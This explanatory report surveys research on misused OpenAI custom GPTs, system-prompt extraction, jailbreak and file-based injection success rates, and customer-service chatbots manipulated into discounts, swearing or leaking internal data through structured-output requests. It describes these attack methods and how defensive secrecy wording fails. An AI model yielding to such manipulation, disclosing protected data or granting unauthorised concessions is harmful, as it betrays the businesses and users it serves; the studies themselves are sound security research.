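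To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers hand-labelled 459 GPTs that the model had scored at 0.5 or higher and compared their labels with its scores. A cut-off of 0.70 worked best. Of the GPTs above it, 74% were misused, and it caught 83% of the misused ones in the sample. In the full collection, 3,166 GPTs passed the cut-off. Two researchers read the public text of each, agreed about 86% of the time, and kept a GPT only if both considered it misused.

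That left 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders. None involved child sexual abuse material, so ten categories remained. The numbers below add up to more than 2,051 because some GPTs broke the rules in more than one way.

| Category | Misused GPTs |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 |
| Fraud | 544 |
| Economic harm | 338 |
| Pornography | 174 |
| Physical harm | 156 |
| Malware | 148 |
| Hate speech | 123 |
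| Privacy violation | 50 |
| Political lobbying | 26 |
| Government decisions | 8 |

Many of these GPTs were less sinister than their category names suggest. OpenAI's ban on fraud covered plagiarism and cheating in coursework, and the most typical words in the fraud category came from GPTs advertised as able to hide AI-generated text from detectors. The economic harm category included gambling, and many of its GPTs gave tips on sports betting, which broke OpenAI's policy but would be legal in many countries.

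Use was very uneven. The misused GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total. A single GPT for evading AI detectors accounted for about 300,000 of these and ranked 18th in the Writing category. More than two-thirds of the misused GPTs had no reviews.

Most builders of misused GPTs were not dedicated offenders, as about 92% had made only one. But on 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened, one builder made 97 GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. Builders of misused GPTs were slightly more likely than other builders to link a LinkedIn account (7.8% compared with 5.5%), so many apparently saw no need to hide.

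### What they did when asked

A GPT advertised as offering forbidden help may still refuse to give it, so the researchers tested misused GPTs with a browser extension that opened each one and submitted its conversation starters. Testing every GPT in the store would have taken years under OpenAI's usage limits, so they tested only the 1,314 misused GPTs that had starters.

The extension recorded 4,579 conversations containing 28,464 "flows", or messages between parts of the system. The flows include tool calls and their results, which users do not see, so the researchers could tell which tools each GPT had used.

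Of the GPTs tested, 1,050 (79.91%) answered at least one conversation starter without calling a tool, and 73.51% of all conversations involved no tool calls. Nearly nine in ten misused GPTs had web search switched on but rarely needed it. When a custom GPT calls no tool, only its builder's instructions distinguish it from plain ChatGPT.

One such GPT offered advice on crossing borders without permission and answered a question that OpenAI's safeguards would normally have blocked. The researchers extracted its hidden instructions and found the DAN persona. OpenAI had blocked most catalogued jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 by November 2023, yet this one still worked in 2024. It may have been more effective because it was in the builder's instructions, which outrank a user's message, but one example on a different model is not enough to establish that.

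The researchers then had a language model judge whether each reply answered the question. The table gives the share of conversations that contained an answer, for the five categories where at least some GPTs used an external API.

| Category | No tools | OpenAI's own tools | External API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.2% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Pornography | 77.5% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Fraud | 58.8% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
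| Economic harm | 77.0% | 92.4% | 64.3% |
| Privacy violation | 57.8% | 66.7% | Too few cases |

Shen and colleagues emphasise that GPTs that called an external API answered questions about illegal activity 22.81 percentage points more often than those that used no tools. An outside service can help a builder avoid the model's restraints. One GPT fetched adult videos from a Japanese website and displayed them in the chat, so the model did not have to write anything explicit. Few builders set up such connections, but builders of misused GPTs did so more often than others (4.4% compared with 2.6%).

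But the advantage of an external API is plausible rather than settled. The figures rest on only 49 conversations with 22 GPTs. In the economic harm category, these GPTs answered less often than those without tools, largely because their connections failed. In the illegal activity category, they always answered, but the judging model rated their replies slightly less harmful on average, at 3.07 on a scale of 1 to 5 compared with 3.32.

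It is also hard to tell how much the customisation itself contributed. The researchers tried only one of the starters on plain GPT-4o, and an ordinary chatbot might well have answered many of the others, such as a question about tonight's football odds, which needs no jailbreak. The study advises OpenAI to run the missing test by putting the same forbidden questions to a suspicious GPT and to the original model to see whether the GPT behaves worse.

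### Malicious links on innocent-looking GPTs

A careful fraudster would not reveal the fraud in a GPT's store description, so Shen and colleagues looked for hidden intentions in the web domains linked to GPTs. They extracted 26,275 domains from the GPTs' public details, followed any redirects, and checked the results with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four vendors flagged it.

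The researchers found 50 malicious domains, belonging to 50 builders and displayed on 446 GPTs. Security vendors had labelled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and two as spam; some had more than one label. Google's own list of unsafe sites contained only three of the 50, so OpenAI could have missed most of them even if it had checked that list.

One builder made 21 GPTs about subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency. The GPTs' descriptions promised high profits and pointed users to the website listed next to the builder's name. VirusTotal rated that site harmless, but it forwarded visitors to a phishing site. Three builders used this kind of redirect. Another builder published 80 GPTs with titles suggesting a coder, a logo designer or a news service, each linking to a site that security vendors had labelled as malware. Users had interacted with these GPTs 139,435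 times, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many users clicked the link.

This danger comes from the page around the chatbot and has little to do with overriding instructions. The chatbot may do exactly what its description promises and obey every rule, but safety training cannot stop a user from clicking a link on the page that the model didn't write.

### How common misuse was

The 2,051 misused GPTs make up a small share of those collected:

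2,051 / 755,297 ≈ 0.0027, or about 0.27%.

That is roughly one GPT in 368. Adding the 446 GPTs with malicious links would raise the share to 0.33% if none of them were already among the 2,051.

The true share was almost certainly higher, because nearly every step of the method tended to leave out doubtful GPTs. The researchers saw only public text, so they missed any GPT with an innocent description, forbidden instructions and no suspicious link. They discarded every case on which the two reviewers disagreed. The cut-off score also excluded four misused GPTs that the researchers later found by searching the lower-scoring ones for the word "jailbreak". Three of the four had scored 0.69.

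The researchers also checked 120 GPTs drawn at random from those the scoring system had cleared, and found no misuse. If a share *p* of the cleared GPTs were misused, the chance of drawing 120 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with more than 18,000 missed GPTs, although it gives no reason to think there were that many.

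An earlier count suggests a figure in between. Dongxun Su and colleagues reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand for *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) and found eight that were misused, or 0.8%. At that rate, the GPTracker collection would contain about 6,000 misused GPTs. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the two teams may have defined misuse differently, but the comparison suggests that 0.27% is too low.

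These findings include GPTs that broke the rules, whether or not they delivered what they advertised. GPTs in the hate speech category answered fewer than half of their own conversation starters, so the number that worked as jailbreaks could be much smaller than the number that offered forbidden help. The study also covers only GPTs that a search for common English words could find, not those that people built for private use or shared by link.

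### Removals and returns

On 11 September 2024 the researchers reported to OpenAI all 1,804 misused GPTs they had identified by then. By 25 September OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them, or 73%. This was by far the largest wave of removals of misused GPTs during the study, and more followed over the next few weeks. On 12 November the researchers reported another 247.

Many of the GPTs on the first list had been public for months. OpenAI took down most of them within two weeks of receiving the list, so the main difficulty seems to have been finding them. Yet the researchers had found them using public information and one of OpenAI's own cheaper models. OpenAI could have run a similar check itself and also used the GPTs' hidden instructions as evidence.

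Only five of the 1,634 builders put a misused GPT back after OpenAI had removed the original. One had published a GPT on 31 May 2024 with the word "JAILBROKEN" in its name. It disappeared around the end of July, and on 3 August the builder published a new version without that word. The researchers collected their last data only a month after the main wave of removals, so they would have missed later returns. They suggested that OpenAI keep a record of each builder's conduct, because reviewing each GPT separately doesn't take the builder's earlier violations into account.

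### Retirement in stages

OpenAI is closing down custom GPTs. By 18 August 2026, people with personal accounts, paid or free, could no longer create or publish new ones, according to a note in the OpenAI forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Organisations with Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts still could, if their settings allowed it.

OpenAI announced the planned retirement of GPTs on 11 September in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. On 26 October it stopped allowing new GPTs in the affected Enterprise workspaces, the shared accounts of large organisations. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for 11 December 2026, and existing GPTs remain usable until their retirement date.

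Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, can still create GPTs and will keep them until February 2027. Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral also have until February. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gave the day as 11 February, but on 7 December Januschewsky found it given as 28 February in OpenAI's questions and answers. OpenAI tells universities and schools to follow the notice in their own workspace.

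A GPT's retirement date depends on where it was made. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* explains that a public GPT created in an affected Enterprise workspace retires on that workspace's schedule, even for people who use it from personal accounts.

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which are packages of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported that plugins would work in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Builders can convert a GPT to a plugin, and the original then becomes read-only. According to Januschewsky, the instructions, files and connected apps carry over, but the actions, choice of model and public link do not.

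Each converted plugin starts out private, so no GPT, misused or useful, will return to public view unless its builder shares it again. OpenAI warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. The GPTs' own pages will also go offline, so anyone who later wants to study the store's contents will have to rely on copies such as GPTracker's, which lack nearly all of the hidden instructions.

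## Tests of whether custom GPTs keep secrets and rules

The GPT Store did not show builders' instructions, but users could ask a custom GPT for them. Between 2023 and 2025, several research teams asked large numbers of GPTs for their instructions, and most complied. Other teams tested whether GPTs keep to OpenAI's usage policies. Their results vary more, partly because each team defined failure differently.

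### Early extraction tests

In November 2023, the month OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 of them, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by other builders. Their paper, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, uses "prompt injection" in its broader sense. With up to three attempts per GPT, the researchers obtained the instructions of 210, or 97.2%. They also obtained uploaded files from all 24 GPTs on which they tried this. Some of the extracted instructions explicitly told the GPT not to share them.

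Some of the information leaked from OpenAI's servers rather than through the model. The servers returned the names and sizes of a GPT's files, and the design of its connections to other services, to anyone who sent the right request. A GPT's instructions could not have prevented this. OpenAI blocked these queries after the researchers reported them.

To see whether better wording would help, four of the researchers, all experienced at such attacks, tried to get past a popular defensive text. It slowed them down but did not reliably stop them. Each had ten attempts at each of four set-ups, two protecting instructions and two protecting a file, and they succeeded in 13 of the 16 cases. All three failures involved the instructions of a GPT without the code interpreter, a tool that lets ChatGPT write and run programs. The fourth expert got those instructions on the ninth attempt.

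### The 98.8% figure

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) is the source of the often-repeated figure that 98.8% of custom GPTs leak their instructions. Wei and Xue drew 10,000 GPTs from three bands of popularity in a list of 100,000 from the directory GPTStore.AI, and tested them between July and October 2024. They first asked plainly for the instructions. If ten attempts failed, they disguised the request as some other language task.

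A reply counted as a success if it contained the standard sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every custom GPT's instructions. This criterion is weak on its own because the builder's text comes after that sentence. Yu and colleagues had seen replies that reproduced OpenAI's opening but stopped before the builder's text.

Wei and Xue checked the text they had extracted and found that most of it was probably genuine. They repeated the plain requests on 500 GPTs, and for about 80% of these the texts from different attempts were nearly identical. They also used extracted instructions to build copies of 50 GPTs and put the same questions to each copy and its original. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the replies of copy and original averaged 0.814, while two replies from the same original averaged 0.825, so the copies behaved almost exactly like the originals.

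Plain requests worked on 9,515 GPTs. Disguised requests worked on another 161 when a program sent them, and on 217 more when the researchers adapted them by hand. Together, these make up 98.9% of the GPTs tested; the paper's figure of 98.8% comes from rounding.

The researchers held longer conversations with the remaining 107 GPTs about their functions and used the answers to write imitation instructions. They judged 54 of these attempts successful because a chatbot with the imitation instructions gave replies similar enough to the original's. This is a looser standard than disclosure, since a patient observer can imitate many chatbots without seeing their instructions.

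### What defensive wording achieves

Only 2,157 of the 10,000 GPTs had been told to keep their instructions secret. Of these, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to a plain request, and another 17.6% did so in response to a disguised one. About 2.5% gave only an imitation of their instructions, and the remaining 2.5% revealed nothing.

The 22.5% of protected GPTs that withstood plain requests amount to 485 GPTs, which is also the total for the whole sample. All 7,843 GPTs without secrecy wording must therefore have disclosed their instructions when plainly asked, which was the model's default in 2024. (The protected group seems to include the 107 GPTs whose instructions nobody saw, so Wei and Xue must have assumed that these contained secrecy wording.)

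Only about 2,050 of the 9,893 disclosures went against a builder's request for secrecy, so most were not overrides. The relevant measure of obedience is the disclosure rate among GPTs whose builders asked for secrecy, which is about 95%.

The least effective protective instructions only forbade disclosure. Better ones gave examples of typical requests and prescribed a fixed refusal, and the best also described suspicious behaviour and required a stock reply to anything off the GPT's subject. Longer protective passages tended to prevent disclosure for longer. But the GPTs in this comparison came from different builders, and a builder who writes a careful protective passage may also write the rest of the instructions differently, which could explain some of the difference.

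Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) avoided this difficulty by running an experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. They first tested the 96 top-ranked GPTs in the store's eight categories, when custom GPTs ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5. They counted an attack as successful if the GPT printed its instructions as requested. One basic request worked on 77 of the 96 GPTs (80.2%), including all those made by OpenAI.

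On the other 19, the researchers tried a dozen known kinds of attack. DAN-style personas never worked, but filling the conversation with many examples of a compliant chatbot worked on 16. They also asked for details of 40 custom tools and 24 reference files, and got them every time.

Wu and colleagues then rebuilt some of the GPTs from the leaked material and added a passage that declared the instructions protected, listed common tricks and supplied a harmless text to give out instead. The success rate of the best attack on the instructions fell from 96.3% to zero. Details of the custom tools still leaked in 7.4% of direct attempts and 22.2% of attempts that placed the request in outside content.

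Zero is an impressive result, but the new wording named several of the attacks the researchers then used, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to it. Results from the experts in the 2023 study and from Wei and Xue's hand-adapted requests suggest that adaptation makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues call the defence a proof of concept and leave the question of how much it reduces usefulness for later work. A GPT that gives its stock reply too readily would annoy honest users who only want to know what it can do.

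### Why a request for secrecy is weak protection

A website can keep a file secret by never sending it to the visitor, but a custom GPT's model has to read its instructions in order to follow them. A request for secrecy is another sentence in those instructions. It makes the model less likely to repeat them but does not prevent it from doing so.

The model also has to recognise what counts as disclosure. A ban on repeating the instructions does not obviously cover summarising or translating them, and a list of forbidden requests covers only those its writer thought of. Even a complete list might fail. Wei and Xue found GPTs that answered a request their own instructions listed as forbidden. They suggest this happens because models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

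This randomness helps attackers, as it does with jailbreaks, because they can keep trying and need only one success to get the text and pass it on.

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, advises builders not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. A separate service can hold such data and check who is asking before it answers.

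That advice protects the data but not the instructions. Wei and Xue propose a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. A filter on the replies could also block any text that matches the instructions, though it would miss a translation. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is better placed than the builder to install either filter, because it runs the software between the user and the model.

### Hidden or published instructions

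Builders have reasons to want secrecy. Yu and colleagues point out that instructions can take considerable creative work, and that someone with both the instructions and the files can publish a copy under another name. Wei and Xue found 12 pairs of GPTs from different builders with identical instructions. Ten of the pairs were no longer in the store when Wei and Xue checked. Identical text does not show who copied whom, or how, but the results above suggest that extracting the instructions would have been an easy way to copy them.

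Users, however, have reasons to want the instructions published. The same study compared GPTs' instructions with the data they sent to outside services, and found eight GPTs that collected personal details they did not need. One made online CVs and asked users to choose a password, although the outside service generated its own. Users might well have entered a password they already used elsewhere. Nobody could have noticed the mismatch from the GPT's store page.

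In August 2024 Anthropic published the default system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, covering three models, in a section of its *Release Notes*, and promised to keep them up to date. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the release because system prompts can serve as documentation that providers never thought to publish (Willison (2024), in *26th August 2024*). VentureBeat observed that uncovering hidden prompts had become a hobby among jailbreakers, and that Anthropic had released its prompts before they could uncover them. The company's head of developer relations gave no reason for the decision, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*.

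In the announcement, quoted by Dataconomy (2024), Anthropic said that these prompts do not affect its API, the interface through which other companies use Claude. Those companies write their own system prompts, which Anthropic's policy does not make public.

Anthropic also gives away less by publishing its instructions than a builder would. Its product is the model, and nobody can rebuild Claude from a few pages of prose, whereas a custom GPT without files or outside connections may be little more than its instructions. Even so, not all builders wanted secrecy, and many published their instructions on FlowGPT.

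The extraction tests weaken the case for hiding instructions, because a competitor who wants them can usually get them. Hiding them mainly keeps them from ordinary users, who would benefit from seeing them. A builder whose work is valuable would do better to put the valuable part in an outside service that the GPT can query but not copy.

### Three measures of rule-breaking

Three studies estimated how many custom GPTs break OpenAI's rules or help their users to do so. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tried seven attacks on GPTs of all kinds. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) sent direct requests to romance, cybersecurity and academic GPTs. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) examined medical GPTs. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind these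 GPTs, so the rates reveal little about ChatGPT today.

| Study | GPTs tested | Judge | What counted against a GPT | Headline figure | Link with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, seven attacks | About 4,650 from a random sample | Yes-or-no score for each reply | Giving the reply an attack sought | Over 95% inadequately protected | Popular GPTs slightly safer |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 found by keyword | GPT-4o | One bad reply out of five | 58.7% | Negligible |
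| Ogundoyin and colleagues, medical GPTs | 1,500 of 6,233, chosen by number of conversations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public description suggesting a violation | 49.8% | Popular GPTs worse |

The study of seven attacks started from a random 5% sample of the BeeTrove dataset, in which 14,904 GPTs were still online. The results by category add up to about 4,650 GPTs, though journalists and researchers usually quote the larger number. Its researchers tested only 200 GPTs from the store's "Other" category and 200 with no category.

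The researchers used a prepared prompt for each attack. One asked for an email imitating a bank's security team, and another put a request for explosives instructions inside a nostalgic role-play. The researchers also gave the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models without customisation.

| Attack | Custom GPTs that failed | OpenAI models that failed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 96.5% | 4 |
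| Disclosure of instructions | 92.9% | 0 |
| Phishing email | 91.2% | 0 |
| Other deceptive message ("social engineering") | 80.1% | 0 |
| Malicious code | 69.5% | 2 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 |
| Persona in the style of DAN | 6.0% | 1 |

Fewer than 0.5% of the custom GPTs withstood all seven attacks, while 31.4% failed six and 2.5% failed all seven. The claim that over 95% lack adequate protection therefore depends on how many attacks a GPT can fail and still count as protected. It also combines two different kinds of failure, revealing the GPT's own instructions and helping someone commit a crime. The rates also rest on few prompts. The 96.5% success rate for role-play comes from one particular story, and another might have worked on far fewer GPTs.

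Ogundoyin and colleagues measured each GPT's popularity by combining its number of conversations with its ratings and reviews. Less popular GPTs failed somewhat more often on several tests, but requests for a phishing email succeeded more than 90% of the time at every level of popularity.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested custom GPTs with direct requests rather than jailbreaks. GPT-4o wrote five requests for each GPT based on its title and description, then judged the replies against an expanded version of OpenAI's policy. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's in all but about one of 40 test cases. The researchers classed a GPT as non-compliant if even one reply broke the policy, because they wanted to know whether it could produce forbidden content at all.

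The overall rule-breaking rate of 58.7% is an average of three very different groups. The rate was 98.0% among romantic GPTs, about two-thirds among academic ones and 7.4% among cybersecurity ones. A different mix of search terms would have produced a different total. The romantic GPTs were mostly doing what their builders intended. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a GPT that plays the user's girlfriend breaks OpenAI's rule by obeying its builder.

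GPTs in the academic group often wrote whole essays on request even when their stated purpose was something else, including one of the most widely used, which was supposed to search and summarise documents. A cybersecurity GPT refused to supply a monitoring tool when the request said the target had not consented, but supplied it when the request did not mention consent. The attackers in the Talos logs had exploited the same weakness by claiming permission.

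The medical study's 49.8% figure instead measures how GPTs were advertised. The researchers searched the store for 171 medical terms in January 2026, kept 6,233 relevant GPTs, and selected the 1,000 with the most conversations, plus 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then rated each GPT's name, description and conversation starters for signs of unlicensed consultations, scams, privacy violations or illicit activity. It did not look at any answers for this part of the study.

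The cut-off adds some uncertainty. An algorithm set it at 0.45 by dividing the risk scores into two groups, which this kind of algorithm does however the scores are distributed. However, experts who reviewed the cases near the cut-off largely agreed with it. OpenAI's policy on medical advice is a harder problem. Shen and colleagues had found it too unclear to apply, and the medical study had to develop its own criteria from the policy's vague language.

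The share of flagged GPTs rose with popularity, from 33.6% of the least popular to 48.0% of the middle group and 54.3% of the most popular. This may be because popular GPTs have fuller descriptions, which give a judge more to object to. When human reviewers disagreed with Gemini, it was often because the GPT had a vague description or lacked conversation starters.

The researchers measured accuracy separately by asking each GPT a diagnostic exam question five times. About a quarter scored 0.8 or less out of 1, and accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations, so patients do not seem to have favoured the more accurate GPTs. Five GPTs scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, although they had arguably followed OpenAI's policy most strictly.

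### Forbidden requests inside files

The three studies relied on text typed into the chat or shown on a GPT's page. Wu and colleagues also tried to make top-ranked GPTs misuse their tools, for instance to draw a violent scene, list the system's folders or summarise an erotic story. Typed requests succeeded 40.5% of the time. The same requests succeeded 95.4% of the time when the researchers put them in an uploaded file and told the GPT to follow it, and text in a connected application succeeded 92.2% of the time.

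Under OpenAI's Model Spec, text in a file has no authority of its own, but the user had told the GPT to obey the file, so the request should have carried the same weight as if the user had typed it. The much higher success rate suggests that the model was worse at recognising a forbidden request in a file than a typed one. Studies that test only typed requests may therefore underestimate what a GPT can be made to do.

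### Inherited or added weakness

None of these failure rates shows that customisation is to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues also sent their requests to uncustomised GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a comparison missing from the GPTracker study. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five requests. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| | GPT-4 kept the rules | GPT-4 broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT kept the rules | 292 | 14 |
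| Custom GPT broke the rules | 34 | 348 |

The verdicts agreed in 640 cases (93%). For 348 (91%) of the 382 custom GPTs that broke the rules, the base model also broke them when given the same requests, so most of the weakness came from the base model. GPT-4o gave almost identical results.

Custom GPTs broke the rules slightly more often than GPT-4, in 55.5% of cases compared with 52.6%. The verdicts differed in 48 cases. Only the custom GPT broke the rules in 34 of these, and only GPT-4 did in the other 14. If customisation were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be due to chance, since even the same model can answer differently on a second run. But chance would change verdicts in both directions, so the surplus of 20 is a reasonable estimate of the net harm, about three GPTs in every hundred.

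The estimate may be too low for romantic GPTs. One bad reply out of five was enough to fail, so a base model that was affectionate once failed just like a GPT that expressed love throughout the conversation. Several romantic GPTs adopted a fixed persona or linked to outside companion services, and the base models did neither. The comparison also holds ChatGPT to a rule that OpenAI wrote for GPT builders, although an affectionate reply does not make a general assistant a chatbot dedicated to romance.

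Ogundoyin and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion about customisation. None of the eight base models they tested wrote the phishing email, but 91% of custom GPTs did. If the models were otherwise the same, customisation had removed a safeguard from nearly all the GPTs, including those whose builders had no interest in fraud.

That is hard to believe, given how rarely customisation changed the verdict in the other study. The result for DAN-style personas points in the opposite direction, since the persona worked on GPT-4 but failed on 94% of the custom GPTs. A simpler explanation is that the custom GPTs and the base models ran on different versions. The researchers asked some of the GPTs which model they used, and those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo. Such answers are unreliable, and OpenAI moves GPTs to newer models when it retires old ones. The versions are also uncertain in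 the comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, but it tests each custom GPT and a base model on identical requests and gives counts for both.

The source of the weakness determines who can fix it. When Rodriguez and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of cases. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were gone. Removing a companion GPT gets rid of a persona its builder created, but removing a document assistant that writes students' essays achieves much less, because students can ask plain ChatGPT for the same essays.

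## Customer-service chatbots talked out of their employer's rules

A business that puts a chatbot on its website is the chatbot's builder. Some customers can gain from overriding the business's instructions, for example by getting a discount, a refund or a laugh at the company's expense.

### The Chevrolet and DPD chatbots

In December 2023 visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer got it to write a computer program. His screenshots spread, and other users tried to get more out of the bot. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser, posing as a manager of the dealership, got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a resort. Another user,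 Chris Bakke, got the bot to offer him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. The bot called the offer legally binding, but Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* pointed out that it was not.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site. Its chief executive said that people had tried for hours to manipulate the chatbot and had mostly failed, and the logs that Business Insider saw contained many refusals to discuss anything but cars. The chatbot therefore seems to have had an instruction to stick to that subject and to have followed it much of the time. About a day later, The Autopian found that Fullpath's chatbots were refusing every question unrelated to cars. That restriction would have blocked the request for a computer program but not the one for a one-dollar Tahoe, which was about a car.

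A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot of the parcel company DPD to find his missing parcel or put him through to a person. He asked it to tell a joke, then to write a poem criticising the company, and then to swear. It did all three, and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", according to Fortune (2024). DPD switched off the AI part of its chat and blamed an error after a system update, according to Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear*. The company told TechInformed that it had used AI in the chat successfully for years.

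If the update had removed a rule against swearing, the bot didn't override any instruction when it swore on request. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, users may switch off the default against swearing unless the chatbot's builder forbids it. A company that wants its chatbot to stay polite whatever the customer asks has to include that rule in the system instructions.

### Pressing for refunds and upgrades

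The screenshots that went viral showed only successful attempts, so they don't show how often such attempts work. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured this with 100 manipulative messages across ten kinds of customer service, from airlines to video games. Each chatbot had a short system prompt that gave it a role, a friendly tone, a limit of about three sentences per reply, and one goal each for the customer and the business. The car dealer's bot, for instance, had a used Tesla to sell at a target price of $38,800 and was supposed to make the buyer happy without losing the company money.

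The messages contained demands for things like fee waivers, free upgrades, price cuts and other people's records. Two language models acted as judges and scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it met the demand, with a 4 or 5 counting as a success. Zhang adjusted the success rates below for differences between industries, target models and judges.

| Kind of pressure | Success rate |
|---|---|
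| Splitting the demand into harmless-looking pieces | 26.2% |
| Adding pressure, nonsense text or links | 19.3% |
| Claiming a role with authority | 12.3% |
| Disguising the demand, for example in code | 12.3% |
| Telling the bot to forget its rules | 10.2% |

The oldest trick, telling the bot to forget its rules, worked least often. DeepSeek v3.2 was talked out of its rules most often (26.5%), followed by GPT-5 (22.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.0%), GPT-4o (8.5%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (6.5%). GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor GPT-4o, so a business cannot assume that a newer model will protect its money better.

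Differences between industries were larger. Attempts succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline's chatbot and 28% against the hotel's. The rate was 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop, and 2% to 6% for the housing service, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace.

These gaps may depend more on what the messages asked for than on the industry. Most of the healthcare messages demanded medical records, which providers train their models to protect. The published airline examples asked for a refund and a waived fare difference, and no general safety rule forbids granting either. Zhang gives no separate rates for refunds, upgrades and records, so this explanation is a guess. There were also only ten messages per industry.

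The chatbots had no tools and could not issue refunds, so a "success" did not cost anyone money. A bot that agreed to a demand but admitted it lacked the access to carry it out still scored 4. The test also ended after one reply, whereas a real customer can keep arguing and a real company's staff may step in.

### Honest questions that touch several rules

Most of Zhang's system prompts required the bot to follow "all" company policies without stating them, and several mentioned caps on goodwill payments without giving a figure. When such a bot waives a fee, it may have given way to pressure or had no rule to apply.

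Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, gave their chatbots the complete rules. They invented 30 companies with about 29 rules each and had a language model write 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. In one example, a company lets its chatbot describe products but forbids personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks about lunch. The right answer gives the nutrition facts without the advice, and both a flat refusal and a recommendation count as errors.

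Nine models got 33.1% of these requests wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers gave five of the models the same rules one at a time, the error rates dropped to between 2.4% and 4.2%. The longest requests caused hardly more errors than the shortest, so length was not the problem. When several rules applied but did not affect one another, the error rate was only 1.3%, so the number of rules alone was not the problem either.

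The 33.1% figure comes from requests that the researchers had selected to be difficult. When a model wrote requests from the company rules without their method, the error rate was about 4%. But Liu and colleagues also had people label 1,000 real exchanges from one company's working chatbots. The bots made errors in 9.4% of requests that involved one rule and 29.0% of those that involved several. Requests involving several rules made up nearly half the sample and accounted for 79% of the errors.

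A fraudster could exploit some of these mistakes. One chatbot opened a traveller's itinerary before checking who was asking. Another went ahead with a refund requested by a passenger's spouse, when it should have verified the passenger and passed the case to staff. The researchers had screened out requests that read like jailbreaks, although some of those that remained mentioned a deadline or left the customer's authority unclear.

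A chatbot that misreads its rules therefore needs a different fix from one that gives way to a customer. Training a model to put the builder's instructions above the user's may help against customers who demand exceptions, but it does not teach the model how two of the builder's own rules fit together. A business can at least state the order of its rules, for instance by writing that the chatbot must check a customer's identity before giving any account details.

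### Internal data in a different format

A model can also follow a rule and still disclose what the rule was meant to protect. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a client's support assistant before its release. The first 129 attempts were all requests, disguised in various ways, for the assistant to reveal something about itself, and all of them failed.

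The testers then stopped asking for information and specified only the format of the answer, requiring structured data of the kind programs exchange instead of prose. The second such attempt worked. Over the rest of the test, the assistant revealed the names of its components, the exact requests it sent to its tools, the verdicts of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt, although most custom GPTs had revealed theirs when asked.

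The model receives each tool result in full, including details that only the software needs. When a customer asks about an insurance claim, a model answering in prose picks out the relevant details. If the customer asks for structured data, the easiest way to comply is to copy the whole result. A rule against discussing the assistant doesn't obviously apply, because the question is about a claim. According to El Yadini, a guardrail in the system prompt is applied to the question rather than the answer.

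Quarkslab built a copy of the assistant for a fictional health insurer to show how the leak worked without exposing the client, and got the same kind of leak. The testers did not know which model the client used, so they ran the copy on GPT-4.1 mini. The test therefore confirms the mechanism but not how often such leaks would happen elsewhere.

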